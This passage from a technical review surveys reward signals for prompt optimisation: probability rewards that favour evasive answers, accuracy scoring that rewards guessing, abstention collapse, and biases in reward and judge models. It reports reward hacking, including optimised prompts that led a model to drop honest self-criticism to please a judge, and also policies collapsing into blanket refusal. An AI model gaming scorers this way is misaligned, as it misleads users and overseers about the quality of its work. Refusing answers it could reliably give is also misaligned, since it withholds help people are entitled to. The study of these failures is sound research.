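To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness and tested whether the more probable response had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models. Raising a response's relative log-probability from one standard deviation below the mean to one above increased its chance of having the higher helpfulness rating by 17 to 19 percentage points.

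These figures may overstate the bias. Equally correct responses can differ in clarity and completeness, and clear writing is probably more predictable. In a test on four preference datasets, base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. But GPT-4 supplied the preferences in one of the datasets, so the result for that dataset is not direct evidence about what people prefer.

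If training maximises this reward with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal distribution of responses is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

When $\alpha = \beta$, the exponent $\gamma$ is 2, so the formula squares each base probability. In the cough example, the evasive reply gets a weight of 0.10², or 0.01, and the fifteen diagnoses together get 15 × 0.02², or 0.006. If raters find all sixteen replies equally useful, the model ends up evading more often than it names an illness, although it originally named one three times as often as it evaded.

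This calculation applies to training the task model's weights. A prompt policy leaves those weights unchanged, but preference training may already have narrowed the model's answers. If so, a reward learned from similar ratings would favour prompts that bring out the most typical answers. Tests of reward models have also found a bias towards vague answers.

### How uniform model outputs are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a request exceeded 0.8, on a scale where unrelated responses score between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from different models were also similar, with average scores from 0.71 to 0.82.

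Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the comparison with unrelated responses is too easy. Among pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, 20% to 32% still have a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river, although time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

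Models' answers also vary little when the choice is simple. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs vary more than the distribution they are supposed to match.

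Preference training is only one cause of generic answers. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much responses varied in meaning across successive versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model with public training data. In the version trained to reason, supervised training on example responses removed 62% of the base model's variety, and preference training removed another 4%. In the version trained to answer directly, the figures were 38% and 23%.

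Answers can improve even as they become less varied. In the same study, a judge model preferred the final models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. On MBPP, a coding benchmark, 38% of the lost variety came from narrowing among correct programs, and the rest came from removing wrong ones.

A prompt can restore some of the variety. Zhang and colleagues prompt the model for several responses with their probabilities instead of one response. For jokes, this raised the diversity score from 30.0 to 62.5, while the quality score fell from 84.0 to 82.8. A reward for low entropy over the resulting jokes would count the added variety as uncertainty and select against this prompt.

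### Right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

Under exact-match scoring, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason models continue to state falsehoods confidently. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

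The same incentive applies to prompts. Suppose the task model is right 90% of the time on 60 questions and 25% of the time on another 40. The table gives the expected results for three prompts. The last three columns show the average score per question when a wrong answer loses zero, one or three points.

| Prompt | Correct | Wrong | No answer | No penalty | 1 point | 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
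| Always answer | 64 | 36 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.28 | −0.44 |
| Answer only if fairly sure | 54 | 6 | 40 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a penalty, the highest-scoring prompt tells the model always to answer. It produces ten more correct answers but also 30 more wrong ones. With either penalty, the prompt that tells the model not to answer when unsure scores highest.

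In general, if a wrong answer costs $c$ points and the model has probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for answering is $p - c(1-p)$. This exceeds zero, the score for "I don't know", when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold $t$, a designer deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The penalty is one point for a threshold of 50%, three points for 75% and nine points for 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the instructions so that the model can act on it. An optimised prompt could include such an instruction, but it would help only if the frozen model can tell which of its answers are likely to be right.

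### When penalties lead to blanket refusal

On hard questions, a penalty for wrong answers can make never answering score higher than always answering. If the model is right 30% of the time, and a right answer earns one point while a wrong answer loses one point, always answering averages −0.4 and never answering averages 0. A prompt that led the model to answer only the easier questions could score higher than both, but the policy may not find one early in training.

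*KARL* (2026) describes this failure in models whose weights were being trained. Early on, many groups of responses contained only wrong answers and abstentions, so the updates favoured abstaining. Once every response in a group abstained, the rewards were equal and learning stopped. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

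One remedy is to make the reward for abstaining depend on the question's difficulty. In *TIAR* (2026), abstaining scores 1 if all the model's attempts at the question fail, 0 if half succeed, and −1 if all succeed. A simpler approach is to give the same reward for "I don't know" on every question and tune its size. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward could significantly reduce wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

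These experiments trained model weights, but a prompt policy could cause the same collapse with one sentence telling the model to decline whenever it has any doubt. Saving the prompt that scores best on a validation set gives some protection, because the designer can return to a prompt from before the collapse.

### Telling justified abstention from evasion

Abstention is justified when the model's chance of being right is below the level the application requires, or when the question lacks the information needed to answer it. It is evasion when the model could have given a sufficiently reliable answer. The response may be "I don't know" in both cases, so a scorer cannot tell them apart from the response alone. One test is to ask the same question with a prompt that requires an answer. If the model is then right nine times out of ten, the abstention was probably evasion.

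The cough example falls between the two. Each illness has only a 2% probability, so naming one would be a poor guess, but "It depends on several factors" leaves out useful information the model has. The model could express the same uncertainty more usefully by listing the likeliest causes or asking how long the cough has lasted. Kalai and colleagues note that a choice between correct, incorrect and "I don't know" leaves out such responses. They contrast a bluff such as "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which may be the most precise answer the model can support. Exact match gives the vaguer date zero even if it is true.

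### What researchers have measured in optimised prompts

No published study appears to have measured whether prompts optimised with probability rewards lead to more evasive answers. The expectation that they would is an inference from the arithmetic, older work on text generation, and experiments that trained model weights rather than prompts. A direct test would optimise prompts for average log-probability on open-ended questions and count how many responses commit to a specific answer.

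There is more evidence on whether accuracy rewards encourage guessing. Han and Kim removed the supporting evidence from 150 of their 450 HotpotQA test questions. The starting prompt told the model to answer "UNANSWERABLE" when the context was insufficient, but the optimisers' score covered only answerable questions. With the longer output limit, the model abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions under the starting prompt and 87.8% to 90.4% under the optimised prompts. On SQuAD 2.0, another question-answering dataset, failures to abstain fell by 2.0 to 5.7 percentage points.

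Optimising for accuracy therefore did not produce the guessing expected from the incentive. One likely reason is that the optimised prompts nearly always kept the instruction to abstain. The optimisation was also limited, with at most 500 calls to the task model and between one and ten distinct prompts per run, so a longer search might still find that deleting the instruction improves accuracy.

*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) measured a drift towards overconfidence. In one task, the model had to link two words through a chain of common phrases and then list as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid. A judge model read the whole response before grading the links, so honest self-criticism could lower the reward. GEPA's prompts made the task model more likely to leave out or soften the criticism, for example by asserting that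 every link was valid. However, in most of these experiments the instructions to the prompt-writing model explicitly encouraged it to look for exploits, so the result is weak evidence of how often such a drift would arise without that encouragement.

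## How learned preference scorers are built and used

Learned scorers can grade an essay or give credit for a true but vaguer answer, which exact match cannot do. A reward model learns from people's choices between responses, while a judge model is a general language model given written grading instructions. Both give every output a graded score, but they make mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit.

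### Training a reward model on comparisons

The training data consist of requests, each with two responses and a record of which one a person preferred. The standard method, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives response $y$ to request $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and assumes that the chance of a person preferring $y_a$ to $y_b$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

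$$P(y_a \succ y_b\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_a)-r(x,y_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

For example, a customer asks about a late parcel. Response A explains how to trace it, and response B only apologises. If the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4, the difference of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that a person prefers A. Equal scores would mean 50%, and a difference of 2 would mean 88%.

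Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})-r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, and training widens the gap slightly. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.17, and training pushes the scores the other way about twice as hard. The model is usually a language model with one extra layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a single number.

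To score a prompt $p$, a designer can average the reward over $K$ requests:

$$R(p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r\big(x_k,\,M(p,x_k)\big)$$

Like the verifier in cross-model scoring, the reward model should score responses against the original request $x_k$, not the rewritten prompt, so that the policy cannot gain by substituting an easier request. All candidates should also answer the same requests, because adding 10 to the scores of both responses to a request leaves the training loss unchanged, and so scores for different requests need not share a zero point.

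A simple choice between two responses does not record how much better the preferred one was. Lambert reports that Llama 2's developers added a margin to the loss for strong preferences, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as they scaled up.

### Judge models

A judge model needs no preference data. Lambert reproduces a well-known judge prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The judge receives a question, two answers and a list of qualities to consider, such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, then writes a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. A judge can also grade one response at a time, for instance from 1 to 5.

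Grades can be averaged into a reward, but comparisons need a reference point, such as the task model's responses under the starting prompt. If a candidate prompt's responses win 12 of 20 comparisons, tie four and lose four, counting each tie as half a win gives a reward of 0.70. The order of the two responses should be random, because some judges are biased towards responses in a particular position.

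Lambert notes that prompted judges tend to do worse than trained reward models on benchmarks that test scorers against known preferences. Prompted judges are more convenient, however, because a designer can change the criteria by editing the instructions.

### Rewarding both the answer and the prompt

Savolainen, Bastianelli and colleagues (2026), in *TAPR*, used GRPO to train small language models to rewrite instructions for a frozen 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward gave equal weight to two scores. The first was for the Llama model's answer, and came from judges for most tasks and from a check of the final number for maths. For the second, judges rated the rewritten prompt from 0 to 5, based on whether it kept the original meaning and followed common advice on prompt writing. Two models acted as judges, and the reward averaged their scores.

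The table gives accuracy, in percent, with Phi-4-mini as the rewriter.

| Instruction | Natural Questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.3 | 82.4 |
| Rewritten before training | 48.8 | 11.9 |
| Trained without the prompt-quality score | 57.2 | 82.8 |
| Trained with both scores | 59.2 | 83.6 |

Most of the improvement on GSM8K came from correcting the untrained model's bad rewriting, which had turned the original one-word instruction, "SOLUTION", into a request for a Python function. The gains over the original instructions are small, and each comes from a single training run tested on 1,000 questions. GPT-4o-mini, one of the two training judges, also graded the Natural Questions test, so some of the gain on that test may reflect this judge's particular standards.

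Without the prompt-quality score, the rewriter learned to leave the instructions almost unchanged. The score probably helped because it can distinguish between prompts that lead to equally good answers. But a rewriter can also raise the score by writing prompts that look professional and don't improve the task model's answers. Savolainen and colleagues caution that much of the rise in reward may have come from meeting the prompt-quality criteria.

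The summarisation results also show that grades and comparisons from the same judge can rank prompts differently. On news articles, the judge's average grade was 3.37 out of 5 with the original instruction, 3.78 with the trained Phi model's prompt and 3.44 with a trained Llama model's prompt. When the judge compared summaries directly with those from the original instruction, the summaries from Phi's prompt won 46% of the time and those from Llama's prompt won 63%. A designer would therefore keep Phi's prompt if choosing by grades, but Llama's if choosing by comparisons.

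### Comparing outputs without reference answers

Search methods can use comparisons directly, because they only need to decide which prompt to keep. In Xiang, Zhang and colleagues' *Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (2025), a language model revises the current best prompt, and the task model uses the revision to answer three sample questions. A judge then compares the new answers with the old ones four times, in random order. If the new answers win, the revised prompt replaces the old one. Each round takes eight model calls, and the search runs for ten rounds.

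On five benchmarks, the resulting prompts averaged 66.9, compared with 61.6 for asking the question directly and 65.0 for the best hand-written prompt. The best rival method, which used reference answers, averaged 66.6 and cost $4.51 per dataset, compared with $0.15 for this method. The benchmarks used stored answers, so the scores do not depend on the judge's opinion. The results show that a judge can be a useful substitute for labels on tasks like these, but they do not show that it works equally well on open-ended writing, which has no stored answers to check it against.

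*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) also chooses which pair of prompts to compare next, favouring the most informative comparisons. Its gains persisted with judges from other model families, which is some evidence that the prompts did not merely suit one judge.

### Predicting success without running the task model

A scorer that takes only the question and the prompt as input can rate a candidate prompt without calling the task model, whereas one that scores responses needs at least one call for every candidate. *Query-Dependent Prompt Evaluation and Optimization with Offline Inverse RL* (Sun, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2023) introduced an early example of the first kind, Prompt-OIRL, which predicts correctness on arithmetic problems instead of human preference.

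The training data came from tests of six known prompts, such as "Let's think step by step". Each record contains a question, a prompt and a label $c$, which is 1 if the task model answered correctly and 0 if not. Prompt-OIRL converts the question and prompt into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and gives them to XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. If $q$ is the predicted chance of success, the loss is

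$$\mathcal{L}=-c\ln q-(1-c)\ln(1-q)$$

A prediction of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22 if the answer was right and 1.61 if it was wrong. Each record has its own label, so the method does not need pairs.

For a new question, a language model writes a batch of candidate prompts, and Prompt-OIRL picks the one with the highest predicted chance of success. The task model then runs once, using that prompt. With 110 candidates and GPT-3.5 as the task model, this costs about $0.0006 per question, compared with about $0.10 for having GPT-3.5 answer with every prompt and check its own answers.

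The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for a scorer trained on five of the six prompts. Both columns use new questions. MAWPS and SVAMP are sets of short arithmetic word problems.

| Dataset and task model | Prompts used in training | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| MAWPS, GPT-3.5 | 96.0 | 80.3 |
| MAWPS, Llama-2-7B | 79.5 | 65.8 |
| MAWPS, TigerBot-13B | 95.0 | 49.6 |
| SVAMP, GPT-3.5 | 96.2 | 86.1 |
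| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 65.6 | 64.8 |

If some questions are easy with any prompt and others are hard with any prompt, a scorer can predict success accurately while ignoring the prompt. High accuracy therefore does not show that the scorer can choose between prompts. On GSM8K with GPT-3.5, even the accuracy is unimpressive. About 66% of the predicted successes were real, the same as the overall accuracy. A scorer would get the same result by predicting success almost every time.

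The results of the selected prompts are better evidence. With training data from several prompts, choosing a prompt for each question did 8.8% better than using the best single prompt for every question. Most of this gain came from matching known prompts to questions, since adding new candidate prompts improved results by only 1.8%.

*IPR* (2025) also predicts the score a reward model would give a response before any model has written it. Its predictor was trained on more than 1.5 million examples. IPR uses the prediction to choose which language model should handle a request, not to improve the prompt. Its errors can come from the reward model or from the prediction of that model's score.

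### Early uses in image generation and chat

Promptist, from Hao, Chi and colleagues' *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2022), trained a policy to rewrite prompts for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The policy was GPT-2, a small language model, which first imitated prompts written by experienced users and then trained with PPO. For an original prompt $x$ and a rewritten prompt $y$, the reward before the KL penalty was

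$$R=\big[g_{\text{aes}}(i_y)-g_{\text{aes}}(i_x)\big]+\min\big(20\,g_{\text{CLIP}}(x,i_y)-5.6,\;0\big)$$

where $i_x$ and $i_y$ are the images from the two prompts. The aesthetic score $g_{\text{aes}}$ comes from a predictor trained on human ratings of images. CLIP is a model that measures how well an image matches a text, and the second term compares the new image with the user's original words. It is zero when the match is at least 0.28 and negative below that, so it penalises irrelevant images without rewarding a closer match.

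On prompts from real users, the aesthetic score rose from 5.47 to 6.26, while the match with the original request fell from 0.28 to 0.26. In the reward formula, the aesthetic gain adds 0.79 and the weaker match subtracts 0.4, so the total reward rises. Hao and colleagues considered a match of about 0.26 close enough.

Human raters generally preferred images from the optimised prompts to those from the original ones, but the advantage over hand-engineered prompts was smaller. The optimised prompts also changed the style. "The roof is wet from the rain" gained terms such as "digital painting" and "concept art", which would not suit a user who wanted a photograph. *VisualPrompter* (2025) found that Promptist's prompts improved the match between image and text with some generators and reduced it with others.

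*Learning to Sample Effective and Diverse Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) uses Promptist's reward formula, and *Dynamic Prompt Optimizing for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) adds PickScore to it, a scorer trained on human preferences between images.

Preference data can also train a prompt writer without a reward model. For *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected about 14,000 requests, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They had ChatGPT rewrite each request to ask explicitly for whatever had made the preferred response better, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the rewrites.

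In comparisons judged by GPT-4, GPT-3.5's responses to requests rewritten by BPO won 22.0 percentage points more often than they lost against its responses to the original requests. The margin was 10.1 points for GPT-4's own responses and 8.8 for Claude 2's. BPO never maximises a score, so its training does not favour rewrites that a scorer mistakenly rates highly. It can still copy biases in the preference data, some of which came from AI models.

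### Accurate scorers that teach slowly

A policy learns slowly when its outputs get nearly equal scores, even if the scores rank them correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure the spread of scores with reward variance, the average squared distance of the scores from their mean over the outputs the policy is likely to produce.

Suppose one scorer gives four candidates 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, while another gives them 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Both rank the candidates correctly, so both are perfectly accurate, but the variances of their scores are 0.000125 and 0.085. Razin and colleagues proved a lower bound on the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so with everything else equal, it is about nine times higher for the first scorer.

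Because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, the best candidate gets an advantage of about 1.3 or 1.4 with either scorer. But if randomness in the task model's answers shifts each score by about 0.05, the first scorer's ranking will be mostly due to chance, while the second's will usually stay the same. *MAPRO* (2025) instructs its judge to keep the scores of candidate prompts more than 0.05 apart, but this does not solve the problem because it forces a difference even between equally good prompts.

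Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training the weights of Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They used a strong reward model, in place of people, as the true objective. They trained the other scorers on its preferences, using different mixtures of Pythia's responses and responses from an existing dataset. The table gives their accuracy at ranking pairs of responses, after the researchers put all the scorers on a common scale.

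| Scorer | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on dataset responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on dataset responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| The true objective | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| The true objective with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

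The compressed scorer never ranked a pair wrongly, yet training on it improved the true objective much more slowly than training on less accurate scorers. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training requests), training on one of the learned scorers worked better than training directly on the true objective. Across the scorers, improvement after one epoch had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy matters more in longer training, when errors in the scorer can make the true objective fall.

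Reward variance also depends on the model that produces the outputs. Among four public reward models, the one that worked best for training differed from one language model to another. For a prompt policy, reward variance depends on how much the candidate prompts change the task model's answers, so a scorer that worked with one task model may not distinguish well between another's answers.

Methods that pick the highest-scoring candidate do not have this problem. A perfectly accurate scorer always ranks the best candidate first, even when the scores are close, so Prompt-OIRL needs a correct ranking more than widely spread scores.

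*TRPrompt* (Nica, Zakazov et al., 2025) takes a different approach to weak numerical signals and trains the prompt model on written feedback. Unlike a score of 0.52, a written comment can identify what is wrong with a prompt.

### Why scorers lose accuracy during optimisation

A scorer tends to make larger errors on outputs unlike its training examples, because nothing in training corrected those errors. This problem is called distribution shift. Optimisation makes it worse by favouring outputs that the scorer overrates.

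Suppose 99 ordinary prompts have a true quality of around 0.6 and the scorer ranks them perfectly. One strange prompt has a true quality of 0.3, but the scorer gives it 0.9, the highest score. The scorer misranks only the 99 pairs that include the strange prompt, out of 4,950, so it is still 98% accurate. A policy that maximises the score will nevertheless learn to write the strange prompt, which is the worst of the hundred.

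In Razin and colleagues' experiment, the scorer trained only on dataset responses correctly ranked 76.2% of dataset pairs but only 58.7% of pairs from Pythia, even before reinforcement learning on Pythia began. Training with scorers that showed this pattern worked poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

Prompt-OIRL has the same weakness with new prompts. Its accuracy on MAWPS fell from 95.0% to 49.6% for TigerBot, which is about chance. Its predictions of success were right 79.5% of the time, so most of the errors were correct answers that it had predicted would be wrong. In that case, a policy would be more likely to miss good new prompts than to exploit bad ones.

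Freezing the task model limits how strange its responses can become, but it does not protect a scorer that reads only the question and prompt. The policy could find wording that the scorer rates highly but the task model cannot use, and no one would notice until they ran the prompt.

Training the scorer on the current policy's outputs can make it more accurate on them. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, training only on Pythia's responses raised accuracy on those responses from 58.7% to 66.0%, but accuracy on the dataset fell to 63.0%. Training on an even mixture of Pythia's responses and the dataset's kept most of the advantage of each. But as the policy changes, these examples go out of date and the scorer needs new ones.

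Another remedy is to include a wide range of prompts from the start. *Knowing How to Edit* (2025) uses 11,530 prompts of deliberately varied quality to train a scorer that evaluates prompts without running them. Some came from templates, some came from language models, and the rest combined parts of two prompts. Weak examples are useful because a scorer trained only on good prompts can't learn to recognise bad ones.

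## Hidden biases in reward models and judge models

A scorer can also be wrong about outputs that look ordinary. In early 2026, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led RewardBench 2, a benchmark that tests whether reward models prefer the better response. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) reports that, on many conversational requests, the model gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between words. A bias like this is hidden because the scorer rewards a feature nobody asked for but still does well on standard benchmarks.

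### Why benchmarks miss these biases

Suppose a scorer measures quality perfectly on a ten-point scale but adds half a point for any response formatted as a list. If the better response in every benchmark pair leads by at least one point, the scorer ranks every pair correctly. Training a prompt policy often involves closer comparisons. One prompt might produce prose answers worth 7.0, and another might produce lists worth 6.8, which the scorer rates at 7.3. Training then favours the worse prompt. As the candidates in a group become more alike in quality, the half point decides more of the comparisons.

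The benchmark's own labels can contain the same bias. *UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict which response the benchmark counts as better. Strong cues included a didactic opening on the maths questions and markdown headers on the factual ones. Learning these cues would raise a scorer's benchmark score.

### Isolating one feature

Comparing the scores of long and short responses cannot establish a length bias, because longer responses may also contain more information. A better test uses two versions of the same response that differ in only one feature. Researchers usually have a language model write them.

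The rewriting model may also polish the text, which could raise the score for unrelated reasons. To reduce this problem, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote each response twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites, so both versions had been through the same model.

They then calculated two measures over $N$ pairs:

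$$\text{skew}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i,\qquad \text{miscalibration}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|s_i-h_i|$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the scorer prefers the version with the feature and 0 if not, and $h_i$ is the same for the majority of human judges. Skew is how often the scorer prefers the version with the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. A scorer can match the human majority on skew and still disagree with it often. For example, if the scorer and the human majority each prefer the longer version in half of the pairs, but never in the same pairs, miscalibration is 100%.

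### Five features and seven scorers

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features:

- **Length:** extra words that add no information.
- **Structure:** lists in place of prose.
- **Jargon:** technical terms where plain words would do.
- **Sycophancy:** agreement with the user's opinion.
- **Vagueness:** many broad claims in place of a few specific ones.

For example, a specific answer about exercise is "Regular exercise reduces visceral fat, lowering inflammation and diabetes risk", while a vague version is "Exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health, and enhances well-being".

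GPT-4o wrote 100 pairs for each feature. Four reward models and three judge models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) scored them. The reward models had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same Skywork preference dataset. Three paid online workers judged each pair for four of the features. Three of the paper's authors judged the vagueness pairs, because those were about language-processing research.

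The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average across the five features, and on more than 50% for vagueness and jargon. They preferred the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, while people preferred it 20.9% of the time. Unrelated choices at these rates would disagree on about 49% of pairs, so the reward models' choices gave no useful information about which version people liked.

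Length showed a similar gap, with the reward models preferring the longer version 60.1% of the time and people 33.7%. Structure was the exception, as the reward models preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs and people preferred them about as often. Disagreement there was only around 15%.

The judge models differed most from people on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. The reward models did not show this bias.

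The reward models tended to prefer responses with more of the five features (average correlation +0.36), while people had a slight preference for responses with less of them (average correlation −0.12).

The paper's agreement figures imply that all three human judges agreed on about 57% of the vagueness pairs, but only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs. Most votes on length and sycophancy therefore split two to one, which makes the majority a weak standard for those features. The vagueness result is more reliable because its judges agreed more often, although they knew what the study was testing.

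None of these experiments optimised a prompt. But a frozen task model will usually follow an instruction to use lists, adopt technical terms or cover every aspect of a topic, so a prompt policy could produce any of the five features with a one-sentence instruction.

### How the training data contribute

To look for a cause, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs from the dataset used to train all four reward models. When only one response in a pair was structured, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time.

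Even a slight imbalance in pairwise comparisons can give a scorer a consistent preference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if responses with jargon win 54.4% of otherwise equal comparisons, jargon adds ln(0.544/0.456), or about 0.18, to a response's score. Although this bonus is small, the response with jargon will always score higher when two responses are otherwise equal.

An imbalance in the training data is a weaker explanation for length, sycophancy and vagueness. These features had about the same correlation with annotators' choices in the training data as with people's choices on the rewritten pairs. A simple imbalance therefore does not explain why the reward models favoured vague answers so much more than people did. Overlap between features may explain this. In the paper's printed example, the vague answer is also a list of headings, so some of the apparent preference for vagueness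 may be a preference for structure.

### What retraining fixed and what it left

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither response had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response. The chosen response stayed the same, so the feature appeared only in the rejected one. They needed between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature.

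The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Feature | Preference for the feature | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Retraining clearly improved the reward models' agreement with people on vagueness and jargon, but the changes on the other three features were within the margin of error. The models had not preferred structure or sycophancy more often than people did, so training against these features made the models prefer them less often than people do. Average disagreement across the five features fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

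Average scores on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, hardly changed after retraining, even though the preference for vague answers fell by about 30 points. This suggests that retraining had few harmful side effects, but it also confirms that the benchmark is a poor test for these biases.

### Corrections that create other biases

Developers have known about length bias for years and have tried to remove it from newer reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether they had succeeded. They paired wrong answers to grade-school maths problems with correct answers that were either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older reward model chose the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several leading models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one.

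All five reward models they tested also penalised admissions of uncertainty. Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Even when both answers were wrong, the models scored the confident one higher. Taken with Bharadwaj and colleagues' results, this suggests that a reward model can favour vague answers that make broad claims confidently, yet penalise specific answers that express uncertainty.

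Reward models can also be biased towards agreeing with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then preferred the suggested answer 24% to 63% of the time.

Their remedy changes the reward model's internal state. To find the direction that represents hedging, for example, they subtract the average internal state for direct answers from the average for hedged ones. They then remove the component along that direction before the model computes its score. This reduced the biases related to length, uncertainty and the position of an answer in a list. It did not work for agreement with the user, because removing the direction also weakened the preference for agreeing when the user was right.

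Reducing one bias can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this by training the weights of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. They subtracted a length penalty from the reward model's score:

$$\tilde R(x,y)=R(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens in response $y$ and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table gives averages over four runs for each setting.

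| | No penalty | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the model states | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a designer who checked only that and response length would have concluded that the penalty worked. One likely reason for the added confidence is that hedging takes words. With $\lambda = 8$, ten extra tokens of hedging lower the reward by 0.8 points, on top of whatever the reward model already deducts for uncertainty.

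A length penalty in a prompt policy's reward could have a similar effect, since the policy could reduce the penalty by telling the task model to answer directly and leave out caveats. The frozen task model would keep its knowledge, but a prompt that discourages it from working through problems or checking its answers could still lower its accuracy.

Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. That depends on which responses the policy finds during training, and the fixed set may not contain them. None of the 30 papers they surveyed on reducing such biases reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to another feature. They recommend briefly optimising against the corrected scorer, then measuring several features of the outputs, including length, confidence and sycophancy.

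Their objection applies to *BiasReducer* (2026), which edits the final layer of a reward model. The edit improved scores on three bias benchmarks by an average of 6.9 to 18.0 percentage points, but these gains do not show how a policy trained against the edited model would behave.

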